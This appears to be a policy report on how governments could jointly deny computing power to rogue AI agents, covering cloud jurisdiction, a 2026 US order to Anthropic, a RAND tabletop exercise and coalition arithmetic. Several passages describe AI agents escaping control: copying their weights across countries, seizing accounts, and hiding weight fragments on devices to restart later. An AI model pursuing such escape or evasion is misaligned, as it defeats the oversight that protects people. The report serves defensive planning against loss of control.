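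**Tokyo** can act against Datasection and the building. A 2025 law on active cyber defense lets Japanese police neutralize a server that attackers are using to cause serious harm, or order its administrator to do so. An independent commission normally has to approve first, but police can act without approval in urgent cases. The law might not apply if the agents were running but had not attacked anyone. Officials would then have to persuade Datasection to suspend Tencent's account, and the company might hesitate to suspend a customer worth $1.2 billion to it.

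**Washington** has no American operator it could order to switch off the machines. It could threaten to put Datasection on the Entity List, which would bar the company from receiving certain American goods without a license. The threat would be serious, because Datasection is still buying chips. Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre* reports that the company has begun taking delivery of Nvidia's newer B300s. Datasection might give in within hours, but the machines would keep running until it did.

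Datasection probably also needs a license under the November rule to keep serving Tencent after February 17, because Tencent's chips are about 45 times over the threshold. An exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies might cover some of Tencent's work. Lawyers may also dispute how the rule treats earlier deals. In May 2026, Tan called such rentals "perfectly legal", and Morrison Foerster describes some of the bureau's statements about whether they were legal in the past as contestable.

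**Beijing** has no authority over Datasection, but it can order Tencent to stop its own programs. Tencent's engineers could do this in minutes if they still controlled the account. If the agents had changed the passwords, Tencent would have to ask Datasection for help. China's authority over the customer is a fourth kind, separate from that of the host, home and supplier governments, and it is useful only as long as the customer has control.

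| Government | Company it can pressure | What that company can do | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Datasection | Suspend the account or cut the power | Hours if the agents are attacking others, possibly longer if not |
| United States | Datasection, through its chip supply | The same, if it gives in | Hours to months |
| China | Tencent | Stop its own programs | Minutes to hours, if it still controls them |

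Japan is the only one of the three that could be fairly sure of success, so completely denying the agents compute would require Japan's consent unless Tencent could fix the problem itself. The US government's quickest option would probably be to call the Japanese government, a close ally that would have little reason to protect agents that were attacking hospitals.

In a larger deal, Oracle will reportedly give Tencent access to about 100,000 accelerators in Southeast Asia for $7 billion over five years, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*. This deal covers more than six times as many chips, but the US government could cut off Tencent more easily because Oracle is an American company. It could order Oracle to end Tencent's access without asking any government in Southeast Asia.

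### Where an American vendor loses remote control

American companies also sell clouds that they promise to keep beyond the US government's reach. Whether a vendor can shut one down from abroad depends on whether its own staff have administrator access and whether the system can run without contacting the vendor.

| Type of cloud | Who has administrator access | Can the vendor cut off a customer from abroad? |
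|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local region with extra data controls | The vendor | Yes |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon staff who live in the EU | Only by instructing its European staff |
| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS or Bleu in France | The local partner | No, but it can withhold updates and support |
| Fully disconnected system | The customer or a local contractor | No |

In its ordinary European regions, Microsoft offers a feature called Data Guardian, which gives administrator access only to staff in Europe. Those staff still work for Microsoft, so an order to headquarters could reach them.

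Amazon designed its European cloud to keep running indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the company. Some of its European staff have access to a copy of the source code, so they could maintain the cloud on their own. Amazon could still tell the European staff to close an account. If an American order conflicted with German law, the managers in Germany would have to choose which to obey.

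When a partner runs the cloud, the vendor loses direct control. At S3NS, Thales inspects Google's software updates before installing them, so Google should not be able to use one to shut a customer out. If Google stopped sending updates, the agents would keep running.

Some systems on a customer's own premises fall between these types. Microsoft's Azure Local normally has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, the customer can't create new virtual machines, but existing ones continue to work. Microsoft could therefore stop rogue agents from expanding on such a system after a month, but it couldn't stop the agents already running there.

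A fully disconnected system, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell, removes even that link. In Malaysia, a local company called DNeX operates one that uses Google's technology. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many European defense agencies may still be exposed to a foreign shutdown because they depend so heavily on American cloud companies. But if a system really has no outside connection, only people at the site can turn it off. This matters less for rogue agents because a system without an internet connection is hard for them to enter or leave.

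Nvidia's "AI factories", which local companies usually run, are a bigger concern because many of them will have paying customers. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries as of June 2026. Nvidia said publicly in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible tracking and shutdown features. If that is true, neither Nvidia nor Washington can turn off an AI factory remotely, even though nearly everything important inside it is American.

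### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The fastest recent use of a home government's power involved AI models. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic received a US government letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to block all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

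Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government was reacting to research by Amazon, whose staff had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do the same things. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The Commerce Department withdrew the order almost 20 days later, after Anthropic promised to report malicious activity and give the government early access to new models. The department kept the right to impose the order again.

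Anthropic complied without delay and argued afterward, since breaking an export control order can be a crime. For anyone planning to deny compute, this is the most useful part of the case, because the order's legal basis was open to question. Wiley notes that the bureau had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without downloading it, has not received an export. The models became unavailable in every country where Anthropic offered them, and no other government had to agree.

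Cutting off accelerators would be harder in some respects. Anthropic controls every login to the servers that run its models, so it only had to stop offering two models. The chips kept working, and its other models stayed available. Rogue agents with their own copy of a model would not need Anthropic's service. The government would first have to find out which cloud companies were renting them machines, and then send letters to those companies.

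Amazon could also have trouble separating users, as Anthropic did. If it knew that rogue agents were somewhere in its Singapore region but could not tell which accounts they were using, it might have to suspend thousands of legitimate customers to be sure of stopping them. The June order had that effect on Anthropic's users for nearly three weeks. Singapore's government would probably object to such a shutdown.

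### Did the June order push governments to build their own capacity?

There is little evidence so far that any government started a computing project because of the June order. The order gave supporters of the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act an argument, but both that proposal and the wave of national projects in CNAS's index came before it.

The most direct official warning came from five American senators, who asked the administration in August how it would avoid driving customers and allies toward Chinese AI. They wrote that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" made Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more attractive. A country that adopted these models would want its own accelerators to run them. If local companies operated those accelerators, Washington would lose its power over both the models and the machines.

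In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. The court reacted later that year by deciding to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

Data centers full of AI accelerators are much harder to replace than office software. American companies operate nearly half, by value, of the foreign data centers in Richardson and colleagues' registry, and a government that wanted to replace them would need years to plan, pay for and build its own. In an emergency in the next year or two, the US government could therefore still order the shutdown of a large share of the world's foreign capacity without the host governments' consent. This strongly suggests that the number of governments needed is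 lower than the number of host countries.

Tan argues, however, that the United States can use controls on cloud access effectively only once, because China would respond by relying more on its own chips, and other countries might follow to avoid the burden of American rules. The Chinese government already presses companies to buy domestic accelerators. Each country that moves to a local operator or to Chinese hardware leaves the US government with one fewer company it can ask to cut off computing.

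How Washington uses the power probably matters as much as how often. Host governments would have little reason to leave American clouds if an order were brief, covered only a few accounts, and came with evidence they could check. The June order covered every foreigner and came with almost no public evidence, and the November rule claims authority over chips that foreign companies have already bought. Both had purposes unrelated to rogue AI, but they give foreign governments a reason to build data centers that an American order cannot shut down.

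## Crisis exercises and response plans that test joint action

There seems to be no public record of governments practicing together how to deny compute to a rogue AI. The closest evidence comes from an American tabletop exercise about rogue AI agents, a few plans by researchers, and police operations against criminal servers. In the exercise, Americans playing senior officials wanted China's help quickly. The plans call for international cooperation but don't explain how to get it. Police have shut down servers simultaneously in about ten countries, but those countries were friendly and had months or years to prepare.

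### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The American research organization RAND held the runs, each about two hours long, over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

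In the first half, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players must advise the president without knowing who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their goals are unknown.

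Tracing such an attack could plausibly take a week. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion at Hugging Face, even though the intruders were its own agents.

Fifty people played: seven current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, while the fourth had only officials. Players in all four runs said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital against a rogue AI, so officials as well as analysts held this view.

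### How suspicion of China affected the response

In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought an effective response would require working quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread.

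The players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess in the first few days could therefore ruin a later effort to deny compute to the AI. If Washington sent warships toward Taiwan and then asked Beijing a week later to shut down data centers, Chinese officials might well suspect a trick.

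The players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Isolating a data center is close to denying compute, so it is encouraging that players would consider it before identifying the attacker. But they were judging the consequences from the American government's perspective. If the data center were in Mumbai, Indian customers would lose service, and the Indian government might deeply regret the decision if the American suspicion proved wrong.

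The players also questioned whether their own government, that of the United States, could carry out a large shutdown at all. They expected to need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. They also wanted plans for working quickly with other governments, since the scenario left little time to arrange cooperation. Players in one run pointed out that the agents might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need a secure way to reach anyone abroad.

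The United States and China have since started a government dialogue on AI. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that they use it to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. The dialogue could help officials get to know each other, but guidelines would be of limited use in an emergency that requires shutting down a data center within hours.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Some Chinese officials may therefore already be responsible for handling such an incident, which would give American officials someone to contact.

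### The missing foreign players

The exercise's main limit here is that everyone played the American side. It is good evidence of what American officials might ask for, but it doesn't show how the governments of China, the UAE, India or France would respond.

Foreign officials would bring concerns that no American player had to represent. Emirati officials might worry about losing data center customers. Indian officials would have to reach more than a dozen companies in their public program alone, and French officials might want their own experts to examine the evidence before they interrupted service to Mistral's customers. The players were also unusually well prepared, because RAND mostly invited people who had worked on AI policy or shown interest in it. A minister who had never heard of loss of control would probably take longer to persuade.

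A more useful exercise would have a separate team for each government, with its own intelligence and companies to protect. It could measure how much proof each team wanted, what it asked for in return, and how long it took to decide. RAND plans further runs with better tools for identifying the attacker and with draft response plans for players to criticize, but Smith and colleagues do not list foreign teams among the planned changes.

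### What response plans ask of other governments

Of the published plans for loss-of-control incidents, Gruetzemacher's comes closest to describing a coordinated denial of compute. It sorts containment measures into three classes of severity, with different measures for an AI that deliberately resists control and for systems that get out of control by accident:

| Class | AI that resists control | Accidental loss of control |
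|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, required human checks |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, emergency controls on compute |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Shutdowns in several jurisdictions, cutting of cross-border links |

Class 0 covers anything up to the shutdown of a single data center. For an AI that resists, officials would authorize each further step and keep it in force until they had verified that the threat was gone. For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers "circuit breakers" that trip automatically, the way stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Global circuit breakers would need protocols that governments had negotiated beforehand.

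Governments would consent to automatic shutdowns, or circuit breakers, in advance, so they wouldn't have to agree during a crisis. Gruetzemacher expects circuit breakers to face fairly little political opposition, but the examples are mostly domestic, such as trading halts and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. An international version would probably be much harder to agree on, because a false alarm in one country could shut down data centers in another.

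Gruetzemacher acknowledges that not discussing how countries would coordinate is one of the paper's most significant limitations. Without cooperation, the only way to manage a major incident would be to violate other countries' sovereignty.

Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, include an appendix listing technical measures for emergency shutdown. Cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could check identities more strictly, so that AI agents could not easily rent machines or earn money. Publicity campaigns could ask people not to help the agents. The appendix describes shutting down agents confined to data centers as relatively straightforward technically. That is reasonable where the operator and the host government agree, but the appendix does not cover what to do if they don't.

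RAND's preparedness report is more general. According to its summary, Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers, government AI institutes and other departments "enhance cross-sector and international coordination". They also want governments to share more information, including about tracking computing resources, and want developers to rehearse their procedures regularly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, focuses on the settings in which organizations deploy AI systems, which those organizations mostly decide themselves.

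Neither Gruetzemacher nor Barnett and colleagues name an office to contact in another country, a law that would let its government act, or a deadline for its answer. The summary of Somani and colleagues' report doesn't either. Governments may have more detailed secret plans, but a secret American plan would do little to help an official in Jakarta who had never seen it.

Suppose American investigators find rogue agents in an Indonesian data center on a Saturday night. They need to know which Indonesian official can order a shutdown, whether a court has to approve it, and what evidence will be enough. If nobody has settled this beforehand, they will probably phone the company and hope the engineer on duty believes them.

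Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that a United Nations office for digital technology could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. International organizations could use them without waiting for a new treaty. The office could keep a list of contacts and agree on a standard form for evidence, but it could not order a data center to close. Police already have a partial model in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires every member country to have a contact point available at all hours. China and India have long stayed out of the convention.

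### What one country could do alone

If other governments refused or took too long, the United States might consider acting without them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the country could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. All three are for an extreme case in which a rogue AI endangers the government's survival or threatens to harm people on a vast scale.

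The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Building walls weaken the pulse, and large data centers may be especially well shielded. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The United States would therefore have to explain its plan to them first, which removes much of the advantage of acting alone.

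Another option is shutting down the internet by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This could slow the agents' spread, but the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers would lose their connections too.

The United States could also release AI programs to fight a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would use up the computing resources the rogue AI needed, while a "hunter/killer" would find and delete it. Both ideas are speculative, and either program might itself escape control.

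Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that countries need to coordinate before a crisis. The paper excludes cutting power to data centers, because that is a local measure, and missile strikes, because they would be hard to carry out globally. It therefore doesn't assess denying compute. But if a government's alternatives to cooperation are this bad, every host government whose consent it needs has a strong bargaining position.

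### Operation Endgame

Police have experience shutting down machines in several countries at once. Since 2024, Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, have coordinated Operation Endgame against the servers that criminals use to break into computers, often as a first step toward ransomware.

In the November 2026 phase, police from nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 internet domains, according to Otto's (2026) *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Five are EU members (Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland), and the other four are the United States, Canada, Britain and Moldova. A year earlier, eleven countries took down more than 1,000 servers in four days, according to Security Affairs' *A new round of Europol’s Operation Endgame dismantled Rhadamanthys, Venom RAT*.

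There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how long each phase took to prepare, but preparation clearly took much longer than the action itself. In May 2025 police took down more than 300 servers in four days. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) says the two EU agencies had supported that work since 2024, so preparation took at least several months. In a separate German-led case, police seized more than 100 servers after a four-year investigation, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Police Seize 100+ Servers After Four-Year Investment Fraud Investigation*.

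Some of the criminal networks came back. One, DanaBot, had resurfaced by November 2025 after an earlier phase, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Police first targeted StealC, a program that steals passwords, in June 2026, in the phase that Fadilpašić (2026) describes in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*. StealC kept running, according to VPNLab.io's *Europol takes down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC*, and in November police took down 102 of its servers.

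Nobody appears to have published what share of the servers or networks returned. The 102 StealC servers may be replacements that the criminals set up after June, or machines that police missed the first time. VPNLab.io notes that Europol announced no arrests in November, so the people behind the programs may still be free to rebuild.

### How a denial of compute would differ

All the countries in the two November phases are in Europe or North America, except Australia. They include the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, but not China, India, Japan or any Gulf state. Endgame is therefore good evidence that friendly governments can act together, but it provides almost none about other governments.

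Police could also choose when to act, because the criminals' servers kept running while investigators mapped them and each government got its own warrants. But rogue agents could do serious damage before anyone located them, and they could move. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes, so the agents could make more than 400 copies over that connection during a four-day action like those of 2025. Governments would have to act within hours of each other, and a country that needed two days to decide would be an obvious place for the agents to go.

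Shutting down an AI data center would also be much more disruptive, because it may have thousands of legitimate customers. Police can seize a server that only controls malware without interrupting anyone else's work.

The closest parallel in Endgame is the cleanup of 681 ordinary websites that criminals had hacked to spread a program called Gootloader (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*). Similarly, a cloud company could remove rogue agents from a customer's account and leave the customer's own programs running, if it could tell the two apart.

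A data center that rents out 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, for example, would lose roughly $480,000 for each day it was closed, and its customers could lose much more. These losses are very small compared with the damage in RAND's scenario. But one operator and its customers would bear them, while people everywhere would benefit, so a host government might be tempted to wait for others to act first. Agreeing on compensation in advance could make it easier for that government to accept a closure.

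The shutdown might also have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could hide pieces of its weights on many personal devices, along with a simple program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when it finds reports that governments are relaxing their measures. Police could wait five months before returning to StealC because password-stealing malware does its damage gradually. Governments facing rogue agents would have to keep searching for new copies every day, and the host governments would have to keep explaining to customers why their machines were still off.

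## A calculation of how many governments a denial would need

The US and Chinese governments may be enough to deny rogue AI agents 90% of the world's accelerators. Denying them 99% would probably take more than 20 governments and could take nearly 60. These figures come from a simple calculation and depend mostly on how evenly the remaining accelerators are spread among the smaller host countries, and on whether the US government can act through American companies abroad.

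The calculation ranks governments by the share of accelerators each can have switched off, then adds the shares, largest first, until the total reaches the target. The number of governments counted is the size of the smallest coalition that could reach it. The calculation assumes that every order works, so a real denial could need more governments.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the United States hosts 75% of the world's accelerators, China hosts 15%, and 30 other countries split the last 10% equally. The two large shares match Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, but the equal split is a simplification.

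The United States and China reach the 90% target by themselves. Each of the other countries adds a third of a percentage point, so a 95% target takes 15 of them, for a total of 17 governments, and a 99% target takes 27 of them, for a total of 29. If 60 countries split the same 10%, the 90% target still takes two governments, but the totals for 95% and 99% rise to 32 and 56.

This version counts only host governments. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies run 48% of data centers outside the United States, measured by investment. If the same share applies to capacity in each small country, the US government could cover 79.8% of the world total, or 94.8% with China's help. Each small host would add only the capacity that American companies do not run.

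| Illustrative case | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 small hosts | 2 | 17 | 29 |
| 60 small hosts | 2 | 32 | 56 |
| 30 small hosts, with American authority abroad | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| 60 small hosts, with American authority abroad | 2 | 5 | 51 |

American authority abroad nearly eliminates the need for small host countries if the goal is to deny 95% of compute, but it barely matters if the goal is 99%. That authority covers about half of each small country's capacity, so a coalition aiming for 99% still needs almost every country to deny the rest.

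If American companies ran everything in some countries and nothing in others, the 99% target would take 15 governments instead of 27, or 28 instead of 51. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between. American companies run large sites in many countries that also have local operators, but in places such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues identified over $10 billion of projects with no known American or Chinese operator.

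Counts that include governments' authority abroad are best cases. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies have their headquarters with where they produce. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place there. Companies based in Vietnam hold one position, and four activities take place there. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor production in a country is enough to establish government control.

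### The same calculation with current shares

Epoch AI's newest estimates put 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China. Their combined share is about eight points short of the 90% target, so the two governments can no longer reach it through host authority alone.

The calculation also needs an assumption about how other countries divide the remaining 18%. A more plausible assumption than an equal split is that the second-largest of these hosts has half as much as the largest, the third has a third as much, and so on, which is roughly how the populations of a country's cities often compare. With 30 countries, the largest would have 4.5% of the world total and the tenth 0.45%.

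| How other countries split the 18% | Who can act | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, 30 countries | Host governments | 16 | 24 | 31 |
| Equally, 60 countries | Host governments | 29 | 46 | 59 |
| Unevenly, 30 countries | Host governments | 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Unevenly, 60 countries | Host governments | 6 | 18 | 49 |
| Equally, 30 countries | Hosts, and Washington through American companies | 2 | 16 | 29 |
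| Equally, 60 countries | Hosts, and Washington through American companies | 2 | 30 | 56 |
| Unevenly, 30 countries | Hosts, and Washington through American companies | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| Unevenly, 60 countries | Hosts, and Washington through American companies | 2 | 7 | 39 |

With an uneven split, doubling the number of host countries adds only one government to the 90% coalition, because the new hosts are small. It adds 23 to the 99% coalition, or 17 if the US government can also act through American companies.

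The coalition of two at 90% is fragile because it works only if American companies run at least 44% of the capacity outside the United States and China. The estimate is 48%, from data that end in 2024. If local operators took over a tenth of what American companies run in those countries, the coalition would need a third government. This is probably the clearest way sovereign AI programs could change the number of governments needed. The American share could also be well above 48%, because Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operators of many projects.

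The 48% implies that American companies run 8.6% of the world's capacity in third countries. According to Epoch AI, five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. If those five ran the whole 8.6%, it would take up at most an eighth of their chips, which seems plausible.

Europe 2031, a forecast that names countries, gives a similar result. On its figures for 2031, the United States and China would have about 84% of the world's capacity in gigawatts. Adding France, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Canada would bring the total to just over 90%, if companies built all the announced sites. If American companies ran 48% of the capacity outside the United States and China, two governments would again be enough.

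None of the data are precise enough for a 99% target. Epoch AI estimates that its older list of clusters, the source of the 75% and 15%, covered 10% to 20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025. The newer import records should be more complete, but an error of one percentage point would be as large as the 1% that a 99% denial leaves out.

### What the last 1% could run

One percent of the world's accelerators is still a lot of computing power. The world total in mid-2026 was probably between 35 million H100-equivalents and the 44 million that Liang's figures imply, so 1% would be 350,000 to 440,000. That is roughly a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000.

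The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 16 H100s. The last 1% could therefore run more than 20,000 copies of such a model. A 90% denial would leave ten times as much compute, equivalent to more than two sites the size of Colossus 2.

The share of accelerators a coalition controls is therefore a poor measure of whether a denial has worked. Success depends more on whether the coalition includes the countries where the agents are running and those where they could easily move. If investigators traced every copy to data centers in Virginia and Frankfurt, the American and German governments might be enough, whatever their combined share. If the agents had accounts in 40 countries, a coalition covering 99% of accelerators could still miss some copies.

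### The chance that everyone agrees

A larger coalition is harder to assemble. If each government independently has a 95% chance of consenting, the chance that all of them consent is 0.95 raised to the number of governments. That is 90% for two governments, 23% for 29 and 6% for 56. For a 90% chance that all 29 consent, each would need about a 99.6% chance of consenting.

However, these figures are for a fixed list of governments, and a coalition can often replace a government that refuses. In the illustrative example, reaching the 99% target requires the United States, China and any 27 of the 30 small hosts, so three small hosts can refuse. The chance of getting enough governments is about 85%, rather than 23%. With 60 small hosts, six can refuse, and the chance is about 88%. Dividing the same capacity among more countries does not make a 99% denial less likely, as long as each country's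 share is small and the refusals are independent.

A complete denial fails if any government refuses. The chance that all 32 governments in the example agree is 19%, and with 62 governments it is 4%. Uneven shares also leave less room for refusals, because any government with more than 1% of the world's accelerators can block a 99% denial by itself. In the uneven case with 30 countries, four governments besides the United States and China could do so.

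The 95% figure is invented, and the assumption that governments decide independently is even weaker. Governments watch one another, and allies often follow a larger partner. If the 29 governments belonged to five blocs that each decided together, the chance of unanimity would be 77% rather than 23%. If all of them always made the same choice, the chance would be 95% regardless of the number of governments.

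A visible disaster could persuade many governments at once. Barnett and colleagues expect that leaders may take no major steps to halt AI development until it has already done substantial harm. Governments may also wait for such harm before denying compute to rogue agents. Those that hesitated over a suspicious account in a data center might agree within hours once agents had shut down hospitals in several countries. By then the agents would have had more time to copy themselves, so each government's consent would do less to stop them.

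Governments can also refuse together. If the United States first blamed China for the attack, a danger that RAND's exercise revealed, China and the governments closest to it might all reject an American request. That dispute would do more damage to the denial effort than twenty separate refusals by small hosts.

### Why the spread of chips may be hard to reverse

The coalition counts are based on the chips that exist now. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI development will still be able to do so. He thinks the spread of hardware is one way they could lose that ability.

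Barnett has in mind an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers, and rival states would check each other's compliance. Both require knowing where the chips are. Smuggled chips leave few records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips or refuse to declare the ones in military data centers. A government that had found every chip on its territory would still have to convince its rivals that it had.

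Barnett writes that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible", though in his table of risks he rates losing the ability to track existing chips as only difficult to reverse. He rates releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He argues that the absolute number of untracked chips can matter more than their share. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly.

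Barnett concedes that governments might manage a few non-complying states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. Since the United States and China dominate both AI and world politics, they could also make a deal and bring in their allies. He thinks this would become harder if more countries developed AI or fewer of them sided clearly with either power. A few states with enough untracked chips could still defeat the agreement.

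The argument applies better to a denial of compute in some ways than in others. Barnett's agreement mainly covers training, and he acknowledges that controlling the hardware that could run a finished model would be much harder. Denying compute to a rogue AI would require that control, so if the spread of chips threatens his agreement, it threatens a denial of compute even more.

But sovereign AI programs mostly add chips that are easy to find. India publishes the number of GPUs in its program, and the EU publishes the location of its supercomputers. Such programs may increase the number of governments that have to agree, but Barnett's main concern is hidden chips, which are more likely to come from smuggling and secret military clusters. A program could still add hidden chips if a government moved some of its declared chips to a military site, or if local owners resold them without keeping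 records.

The spread may not be permanent, because hardware ages. Most of today's accelerators will probably be out of service in ten years, so a government that cannot buy replacements will gradually lose capacity. Better algorithms counteract this loss. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year, so the same chip could run more capable agents in 2030 than it can now.

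Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much. He recommends requiring new chips to report their location and limiting small buyers' direct purchases. Those buyers could instead rent computing power from large, easily tracked data centers.

Many sovereign AI programs are meant to avoid renting compute from foreign companies. A government that agreed to rent would keep access to AI but give up the independence it was paying for. If the United States pressed such a policy on unwilling governments, some would probably look for Chinese chips or buy more American ones while they still could. Governments would accept the policy more easily if the large data centers were in several countries and the buyers had a say in how they were run.

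### How quickly supplier pressure works

If a few governments refused to join a denial, the countries that supply their chips could threaten to stop deliveries. The threat is likely to remain effective for several years, because most governments that lost access to American chips would not find enough Chinese ones to replace them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

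Malaysia shows how slowly American pressure works. In October 2026, 15 months after the country adopted its permit rule under that pressure, Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that the authorities had stopped servers that shippers had declared as electrical components.

The United States now requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as DIGITIMES (2026) reported in November. The requirement gives Washington leverage each time one of these countries wants more chips, but does not affect chips already installed.

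Governments that control the supply of chips could obtain a buyer's consent at the time of sale, so that they wouldn't need to seek it in an emergency. For example, a license could require the buyer to suspend any customer within an hour of receiving agreed evidence, and require the host government not to interfere. None of the published American terms for the Gulf includes such a condition. A buyer could also break its promise, and the supplier's only remedy would again be to stop future deliveries.

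### Would state-owned data centers obey faster?

Many sovereign AI projects are at least partly state-owned. A minister can call the director of a public computing center, and the director has no shareholders to consult and usually few paying customers to compensate. If most new capacity were public, each additional government might be relatively easy to work with.

However, most AI computing capacity is private. Epoch AI estimates that the private share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters also grew, but more slowly. In Richardson and colleagues' registry, nearly all supercomputers were public or public-private projects, while data centers were most often private and clouds were most often partnerships. Any gain in speed would therefore apply mostly to research machines, which would be harder for rogue agents to enter than a commercial cloud.

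Private companies can also obey quickly when the penalties are serious, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A ministry that runs its own data center may be slower, because the officials who would order a shutdown may depend on the programs it would stop. A defense ministry might not admit that its data center exists.

Ownership probably matters less than whether the government wants to act. A state-owned site should be among the easiest to shut down if the government wants to, but otherwise there is no private operator that might cut off the agents anyway, as a cloud company could under its terms of service.

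### Could more host governments help?

Because accelerators are concentrated in the United States today, a denial depends heavily on the US government. All the other host governments together could cover only 28% of accelerators if Washington were slow to act, if agents had broken into its communications, or if the agents came from an American laboratory and Washington did not believe they were out of control. With more capacity elsewhere, any one government's failure to act would do less damage.

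Suppose one country hosts every accelerator and has a 95% chance of acting. There is then a 95% chance that a denial covers every accelerator and a 5% chance that it covers none. Now suppose 30 countries host equal shares, and each has a 95% chance of acting, independently of the others. The denial still covers 95% of accelerators on average, and the chance that it covers less than 80% falls from 5% to below 0.1%. But the chance that it covers every accelerator falls from 95% to 21%.

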